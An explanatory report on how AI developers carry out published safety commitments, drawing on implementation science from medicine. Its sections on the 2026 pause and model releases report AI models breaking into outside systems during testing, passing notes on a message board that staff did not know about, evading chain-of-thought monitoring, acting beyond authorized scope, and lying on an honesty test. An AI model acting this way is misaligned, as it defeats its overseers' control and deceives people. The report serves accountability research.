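# Translating AI safety commitments into practice inside development organizations

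## What are AI safety commitments, and what does implementation science study?

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will take or avoid certain actions to limit the risks of its systems. For example, a company may promise to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, or to hold a model back until certain protections are in place. Engineers, security teams and product managers then have to carry out the promise alongside their other work.

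Medicine has had a similar gap for decades. Expert bodies publish guidelines and doctors agree with them, yet many patients still do not receive the recommended care. Implementation science studies how recommended practices do or do not become routine in organizations. The field developed in health care, where it has produced terms for describing this gap and a good deal of evidence on what narrows it.

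### Pledges to governments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists them, starting with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They promised to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, prioritize research on harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

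Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Guarding the weights includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it, and an auditor could compare the access list with the staff list. An auditor would have almost nothing to look for when checking whether a company gives "priority" to research on societal harms. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

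Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a longer and more demanding set of commitments, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organizations agreed to them, including Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each would also set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

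The Seoul signatories also agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments. They agreed to be open with the public about how they were implementing them, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published the change and their reasons.

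### The companies' own frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks, which results trigger safeguards, and who decides. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. Six of the organizations that had accepted the Seoul commitments had not, according to an undated version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, though some may have done so since.

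METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve frameworks down into nine usual parts.

| Part of a framework | What it covers | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures that keep users away from dangerous abilities, such as training a model to refuse | 12 |
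| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing hard enough that the results do not understate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests happen: during training, before release, afterwards | 9 |
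| Accountability | Oversight, inside and outside the company, of whether staff follow the framework | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the company revises the framework | 12 |

These counts record whether a part is present, even in a weak form. Every company wrote something about safeguards on released models, accountability and its own power to revise the text. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, although a capability threshold does little good if testing underestimates what the model can do.

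The wording of these commitments ranges from firm to almost empty. OpenAI's framework says "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", though someone still has to judge when a risk is small enough. xAI makes a far weaker commitment when it introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize", since nothing xAI does could breach that sentence. Elsewhere xAI is more exact than most developers, and METR notes that its framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks.

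Companies also revise these texts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, more than half of them from 2026. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere, since California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. It goes by two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred term for AI. Its four points, as Mascellino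 (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out, ask each company for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
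- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and sees to it that repairs happen.

Recent incidents prompted the language about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

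The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The agreement at first had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the signatories agreed to in early December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a board committee meeting. (Stan names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies.) LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because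 nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It will be easy to see in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to judge the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm to review only a narrow set of controls, or controls the firm had helped design, and still meet the same point of the agreement as a rival that had paid for a thorough review. Desai's objection is a good one, although he runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them.

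The Dumfries House Principles are newer still. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI accepted these ten statements in Britain in early December 2026. They include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

### What implementation science studies

Doctors in intensive care often deliver drugs through a catheter placed in one of a patient's large veins. Bacteria can travel along the catheter into the blood and cause infections, which kill some patients. By the late 1990s, the precautions were well known: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the right antiseptic, using sterile gloves, gown and drapes, and removing the catheter as soon as the patient no longer needs it. Doctors accepted this advice but did not reliably follow it.

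Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit*, addressed that failure in one surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital. They taught staff the guidelines and put all the insertion supplies on a single cart. Each day someone asked whether the patient still needed the catheter. Nurses received a checklist for every insertion and the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days at the start of 1998 to zero at the end of 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit, from 5.7 to 1.6, so the changes probably did not cause the whole decline.

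The cart and the checklist kill no bacteria. Implementation scientists call them implementation strategies, meaning actions that get a practice used, as distinct from the practice itself. The distinction lets researchers pull apart three questions that people tend to run together:

- Does the practice work? Antiseptic on the skin either prevents infections or it does not, and a clinical trial can settle the matter. At an AI developer, the equivalent is whether a filter on a model's answers really stops a would-be poisoner.
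- Is it being done? Someone has to watch insertions and count the skipped steps. At a developer, someone has to find out whether the filter was running on every product that needed it.
- What gets it done? Here researchers compare carts, checklists, training and the authority of nurses. A developer might compare a mandatory sign-off with an automatic block on release.

Confusing whether a safety practice works with whether people follow it leads to the wrong remedy. If nobody on a hospital ward washes their hands, we can't tell from its high infection rate whether soap works. Similarly, a company that skips its own tests and then releases a dangerous model has no reason yet to design better ones. A company can also make the opposite mistake of enforcing a test that doesn't work, even though perfect compliance with it would protect nobody.

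That last possibility weakens the comparison with medicine. Implementation science usually starts from a practice that trials have already shown to work, but AI developers have promised many practices whose value is still uncertain. The 2023 commitments describe testing models for safety and dangerous abilities as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The argument for faithful implementation is therefore weaker for an AI safety practice than for catheter hygiene, unless separate evidence shows that the practice reduces risk.

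Very little work connects AI safety commitments with implementation science. Health researchers use it to study how hospitals adopt AI tools, but in those studies the hospital is the organization that has to change, and the developer only supplies the tool. No study appears to have applied the field's concepts directly to a company that builds frontier models, so any lessons from medicine for these companies are untested inferences.

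### Eight outcomes

For most purposes, it is not enough to ask whether a practice is being done. *Outcomes for Implementation Research* (Proctor et al., 2011) divides the success of an implementation effort into eight outcomes, all separate from the effects on patients. The paper is about health services, so the counterparts at an AI developer are inferences from its definitions. Each counterpart uses the same example practice, testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release.

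| Outcome | Meaning | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | The people involved find the practice agreeable | Engineers think the tests a reasonable demand on their time |
| Adoption | A person or organization decides to take the practice up | The company commits to the tests and runs them on a first model |
| Appropriateness | The practice seems to fit the problem and the setting | Staff believe the tests address risks that their models really pose |
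| Feasibility | People can carry it out where they work | The team has enough specialists and computing power to finish before launch |
| Fidelity | People carry it out as its authors specified | Testers use the methods in the framework, on the version that customers will get |
| Cost | What the effort to put it in place consumes | Salaries, computing time and days of delay |
| Penetration | How much of the setting the practice reaches | The share of all the company's models that go through the tests |
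| Sustainability | The practice lasts | The tests continue after a change of leadership, or when a rival is about to launch |

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a company publishes a framework, tests its flagship model exactly as described, and never tests a model that only its own researchers use. Adoption is complete and fidelity is high, but penetration is poor because the company has left out internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. An outsider who reads the framework can see adoption but little else. Assessing fidelity and penetration requires records or direct observation, and assessing acceptability and appropriateness requires asking staff for their opinions.

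### From published sentence to record

OpenAI's promise about High capability thresholds illustrates what has to happen between making a commitment and carrying it out. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's framework describes part of the work: staff identify how a planned release could lead to harm, choose safeguards against it, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The figures and roles in the following steps are hypothetical.

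1. Published sentence. The company promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks.
2. Internal rule. Somebody turns "sufficiently minimized" into a test that a model can fail. A filter must block, say, 99 percent of a fixed set of dangerous biology requests, and a model that falls short does not ship.
3. Named owner. One manager answers for the rule, and has both the staff to apply it and the authority to delay a launch.
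4. Engineering task. Engineers build the filter and connect it to every product through which customers reach the model. The job goes into the same queue as the rest of the launch work, with a deadline.
5. Check. Someone who did not build the filter runs the requests against the exact version that the company is about to release.
6. Record. The company files the result with the date, the model version, the name of the person who approved the release and any exception that person allowed.

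The promise can fail at each step. The rule may be weaker than the promise. The owner may change jobs and have no successor. Engineers may attach the filter to the chat product but forget the interface that programmers use, or the checker may test last month's version. Outsiders can't tell these failures apart, and without a record, insiders may not be able to either. Small losses also compound. If each of the five handovers between steps preserved the commitment nine times in ten, and the failures were independent, only about 59 percent of commitments would reach the record intact (0.9⁵). Real failure rates are unknown, but this example shows how a company of conscientious people could still break a fair number of its promises.

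The public pledges cover these steps unevenly. The 2023 commitments are mostly published sentences, with some engineering tasks such as restricting access to weights. The Seoul signatories added the named owner in their clause on roles and resources. The Joint Commitment covers more of what happens inside the company. It includes the controls, two sets of people to check them and a board committee to read the results. Its January 2027 deadline for minimum standards concerns the internal rule. For now, though, each company largely decides what those standards will contain, and therefore what its own team and its auditor will check.

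## How far do AI developers keep their published safety commitments?

No outsider appears to have directly measured how far AI developers keep their published safety commitments. Doing so would require checking each of a company's commitments against internal records of what its staff did. The closest substitutes are three sets of scores based mainly on published documents.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had acted on the 2023 commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in managing AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects experts' grades of overall safety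 practice in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Action on the White House commitments | Wording of frontier safety frameworks | Safety practice in general |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators in six areas |
| Evidence | Companies' own public documents, to 31 December 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public documents, news reports and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
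| Lowest score | 13% (Apple) | 8% (Cohere) | 0.33 (Mistral) |
| Highest score | 83% (OpenAI) | 34% (Anthropic) | 2.66 (Anthropic), where an A+ is 4.3 |
| Middle score | 52% (average) | 18% (median) | 0.88 (median) |

The two columns of percentages measure different things. OpenAI scored 83 percent because it could document most of what it had promised the White House, while Anthropic scored 34 percent because its framework covers about a third of what SaferAI wants in a framework.

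### Evidence that companies acted

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They searched for company documents showing that each company had done what the excerpts described, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (about 76 percent). The full team settled the rest by discussion.

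Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but the White House never said what that would involve. The scorers required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection met this standard. Companies also interpreted the commitments generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication.

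All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members may keep their commitments better, or they may have more staff to write about what they do.

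The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. This is the most worrying result in the study, but also one of the least reliable. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, and no signatory had promised to disclose it. Some of the companies hardly develop models of their own. The average also depends heavily on one firm. A results table in a preprint of the paper gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero, which raises the average to 23 percent.

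Other scores are too generous. The average score for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated media was 92 percent, largely because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

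A score of one therefore means a company documented a step in the right direction, and a zero means the search found no adequate document. Implementation researchers would call this evidence about adoption. It provides little evidence about fidelity, or how well a practice is carried out, because a company that ran one careless red-teaming exercise and one that ran a thorough program could both earn the point for internal red-teaming. It also can't show that the pledges changed anything, because some companies would have tested their models anyway.

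### How much the frameworks promise

A company could keep every promise in a weak framework and still do little about risk, so the strength of the promises matters too. Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". They then combined the scores, giving some criteria more weight.

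Eight of the twelve companies scored 20 percent or less. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Because each of these provisions is already in some company's framework, no company can easily say that such a promise is impossible to write down, though one company might not be able to carry out all of them at once.

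The gap between the best provisions and the usual ones is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The composite of the best provisions would score 75 percent in this area, while the median is 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks do not mention an executive whose job is to manage risk.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The ranking also depends on which safety work is counted. Meta scores 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which tracks a wider range of safety work, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

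These scores measure what companies promise, so they could be a poor guide to what companies do. A company with good unpublished procedures would score too low, and one that publishes a detailed framework but ignores it would score too high. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

These results help explain why compliance is hard to study. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a framework doesn't define how much risk is too much, neither an auditor nor the company's own engineers can say with confidence that a model has exceeded the limit.

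### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to judging what companies do. Its staff gathered evidence on each company and sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. They graded against fixed standards rather than against other companies, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each of the six areas and then averaged the area scores.

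Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), and Meta (1.32). The other five companies all scored below 1.

The panel could compare policy with conduct in a few cases. Reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. In the survey, only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to internal deployment, and it indicated that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests came late for dangers that arise during internal use, such as a model tampering with the company's own systems.

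An overall grade covers more than whether a company keeps its own commitments. The indicators include military contracts, positions on legislation, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. A company could follow its own framework fully and still lose marks on all of these. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and four companies did not answer it. Reviewers also criticized several companies for weakening their pledges to pause development, which means changing a pledge rather than breaking it.

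The institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume official reports were true. It publishes the evidence the reviewers saw but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a company has published a document by the date it promised. Several of the Seoul signatories missed their February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had none in June 2026.

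xAI was late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, relates that it published a draft in February 2025, mostly made up of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises by AI companies.

In the August version, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This rule was unusually easy to check. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the rule did not cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. Unless the rule exempted coding models, and Gallagher mentions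 no exemption, xAI broke it within a week. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just within the limit.

In July 2025, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI's draft framework had committed it to sharing those results. Stelling and colleagues, who describe the episode, add that Grok 4 exceeded some of the draft's capability thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and that the final version of the framework left the thresholds out.

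### The training pause of August 2026

The best evidence of a developer holding itself back is OpenAI's announcement on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns. Forlini also reports that OpenAI had found an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its Preparedness Framework committed it to pause development at that level. Critical, the level above High, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

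It would be easy to conclude that the rating triggered the pause. OpenAI's own posts confirm that the pause happened, but they put events in a different order:

- July: OpenAI models escape from a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI suspends some research work immediately. It also pauses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for its latest models.
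- 7 August: OpenAI announces in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached Critical. It pauses any work on Astra that does not yet meet stricter security controls.
- 18 August: In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning is still on hold.
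- 28 August: OpenAI restarts the large run.
- 1 September: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces the formal rating of Critical, and the company releases the model soon afterwards with limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The formal rating came four days after the large run had restarted, so it did not cause the pause. OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-ins, which did not involve Astra, and early signs that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow work on Astra until safeguards were in place. If that requirement began only with a formal rating, OpenAI acted before it had to. But the break-ins might have led even a company with no framework to pause, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the delay was due to the written commitment.

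The pause is evidence of restraint because it burdened OpenAI, which reports delays to its research and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The length and scope of the pause are known only from OpenAI's own account, though Axios quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

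According to the same announcement, before July OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. Forlini reports that the models behind the break-ins had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI's monitoring missed this activity in the same summer that the company showed restraint over Astra.

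In a second case, in late September, OpenAI dropped the release of a newer Astra model. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what it was authorized to do. This is again evidence of restraint, but it is weaker evidence of compliance, because a company can cancel a release for many reasons and the report does not tie the bar to a published commitment.

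### Disputes over what a company promised

By then OpenAI was facing a complaint about the version of Astra it had released. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that on 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. In May, before these launches, OpenAI had published a second framework that sorts models into three tiers of risk in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It did so to satisfy new laws, including a California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

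The group objected most to the omission of loss of control, which the older Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had published Astra's results under that framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document in dispute, gives some support to each side. It sets out the tiers and describes OpenAI reviewing them before it accepts a risk. OpenAI promises to make details of these reviews public at a model's launch, either in the model's system card or elsewhere. An outsider could reasonably expect those details to include the tier, but OpenAI could just as reasonably reply that the text does not explicitly promise this. The framework also states that OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defines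 none for harmful manipulation, one of the four areas it covers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* did disclose that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, when testers instructed them to try. This ability is part of the newer framework's description of its second tier for loss of control. The public therefore received some of the evidence, but not the company's judgment of how serious it was. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI failed to disclose which tiers applied, though it may still have assigned them privately.

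A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and called its own wording "ambiguous". The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work this way, but said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests.

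Some safety researchers thought the framework's wording was clear. Even if it was ambiguous, the episode suggests that the framework was a poor guide to action. Engineers preparing the launch needed to know beforehand whether the safeguards applied, but OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

### Why the true rate of compliance is unknown

Both the assessments and the disputes are limited by the fact that outsiders can see a company's documents but can't observe its work. For example, OpenAI lost a point in Wang and colleagues' assessment because, by the end of 2024, it had not published adequate evidence of a program to detect insider threats, such as an employee trying to steal model weights. In 2026, OpenAI described such measures, including staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. It would have lost the point whether it introduced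 them after 2024 or already had them but hadn't said so.

An assessor who relies on public documents will miss companies that carry out a practice but don't publish enough to prove it. When the assessor finds a practice at 17 percent of companies, the true share is 17 percent if every company that does the work also documents it, 34 percent if half of them do, and 85 percent if only one in five does. Nobody knows what share of the companies that secure their model weights publish enough to prove it, though it is probably low. The true share could also be below 17 percent, since some companies may describe protections that work badly or that staff bypass.

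Google's February 2026 update to its Deep Think model shows how outsiders can struggle to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment. Google had committed to run new evaluations when an update materially increased performance. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Google said Deep Think was running on. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied. It later added that it had conducted additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The public record did not include them, so it would have looked much the same whether or not Google had run them.

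Collecting more cases would not solve this, because the cases that come to light are not representative. Watchdogs search for breaches, and companies announce their own restraint, but hardly anyone reports that a team ran the required tests and found nothing alarming. Companies that publish more also give their critics more to criticize. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers because OpenAI had written some, but it could not make that accusation against Mistral, which has no framework. OpenAI's frequent appearance in these disputes is therefore poor evidence that it breaks more promises than its competitors.

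Even with full access to company records, an auditor would have to decide what to count. A developer that promises to test every new model and tests 19 out of 20 has either kept the promise 95 percent of the time or broken it, depending on whether the auditor counts models or promises. Many commitments are also conditional. If a company pledges to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, it can keep the pledge without taking any action until then. Counting such pledges as kept would raise the compliance rate without showing how the company behaves when a commitment is hard to keep.

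## Why do clinicians fail to follow guidelines they accept?

Compliance is much easier to measure in medicine than at AI developers, because patients can give researchers access to their records. *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003) used the records of 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas to compare two years of each person's care with 439 indicators of good practice, such as giving aspirin to suitable patients after a heart attack. The indicators covered 30 conditions and preventive care, and expert panels had judged each one valid.

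Patients received 54.9 percent of the recommended care. The rate ranged from 78.7 percent for cataracts to 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence. Most of the failures were omissions. Patients went without recommended care 46.3 percent of the time. On the indicators for unnecessary care, they received inadvisable and potentially harmful care 11.3 percent of the time.

The true rate may be somewhat higher, because medical records are incomplete. Only 15 percent of elderly patients had a flu vaccination noted in a chart, but 85 percent said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used patients' own reports for vaccinations and a few other items, and charts for the rest. They estimate that a different method might have raised their scores by as much as 10 points, which would still leave about a third of recommended care undone. They also had usable records for only 37 percent of the eligible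 adults, and it is unclear which way this biased the result.

Later measurements also show large gaps, though none is directly comparable. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* puts the rate at 72.1 percent between 2001 and 2008 for patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. That study used different indicators, so the higher figure doesn't show that care improved. *Population assessment of health system performance in 16 countries* (2024) found that an average of 43.7 percent of people aged 40 or older reported having had their blood pressure and blood sugar checked in the past year. The United States had the highest rate, at 69.5 percent. Guidelines don't call for both checks every year for everyone, so some people who didn't get both needed only one or neither.

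### From awareness to adherence

A doctor who doesn't follow a guideline may never have heard of it, or may know it well and agree with it. *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (Pathman, Konrad and colleagues, 1996) proposed that doctors first become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and finally adhere to it, which means following it regularly at the right times. The researchers mailed questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family doctors and pediatricians in nine American states, and about two-thirds replied.

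| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Newer whooping cough vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopted | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhered | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Almost every doctor knew about the hepatitis B recommendation and most had decided to follow it, but fewer than a third did so regularly. More publicity could have informed only the 1.6 percent who hadn't heard of it. Doctors dropped off more evenly on the whooping cough recommendation, by 23 percentage points between awareness and agreement, 20 between agreement and adoption, and 11 between adoption and adherence. The same group of doctors stopped at different stages on two fairly similar recommendations, so a remedy that suited one might have done little for the other.

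Doctors don't always go through the steps in order. Eleven percent of the doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it, which is why adoption exceeds agreement in the table. The figures are self-reported, so actual adherence may have been lower.

### Seven kinds of barrier

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviews 76 articles, which contain five qualitative studies and 120 surveys. The surveys asked doctors 293 questions about possible barriers to following guidelines, and the review sorts these barriers into seven types. Two types concern knowledge and four concern attitudes. The seventh is external barriers, which restrict what doctors can do even when they know the guideline and want to follow it.

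| Barrier | What it affects | Results in which at least 10% of doctors reported it | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | Knowledge | 36 of 46 surveys | 84% did not know of guidelines from a national task force on preventive care |
| Lack of familiarity | Knowledge | 28 of 31 surveys | 89% did not know the content of a guideline on exercise stress tests |
| Lack of agreement | Attitude | 29 of 47 questions about specific guidelines | 91% disagreed with advice on ribavirin, an antiviral drug, for critically ill children |
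| Lack of self-efficacy (doubt about one's own ability) | Attitude | 15 of 19 surveys | 65% doubted that they could teach patients about nutrition |
| Lack of outcome expectancy (doubt that the practice will help) | Attitude | 7 of 8 surveys | Doctors do not expect smokers to quit on their advice |
| Inertia | Attitude | 14 of 14 surveys | 66% cited old habits as a barrier to new advice on infants' sleeping position |
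| External barriers | Behavior | 11 of 17 questions about lack of time | A hospital with no anesthesiologist at night cannot easily avoid planned cesareans |

The smoking example shows how a sensible doctor can come to neglect a worthwhile practice. Counseling may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3 percent to 5 percent, which is a large benefit across a population. But a doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 of them keep smoking, and can't tell which of the other five quit because of the advice.

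The table shows how often surveys detected each barrier, which is a poor guide to how much each one matters. Of the 120 surveys, 70 covered only one type of barrier and none covered more than five. Inertia turned up in all 14 surveys that covered it, but the other 106 left it out. A researcher who asks doctors only whether they have heard of a guideline can find only an awareness problem, and will naturally recommend more publicity.

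Doctors' answers also depend on how general the question is. At least a tenth of doctors raised an objection on 41 of 43 survey questions about guidelines in general, compared with 29 of 47 questions about a particular guideline. Many doctors approve of guidelines and object to them at the same time. *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines*, a review of surveys, found consistently high satisfaction with guidelines, although about 53 percent of clinicians thought guidelines were meant to cut costs and 30 percent found them impractical or too rigid.

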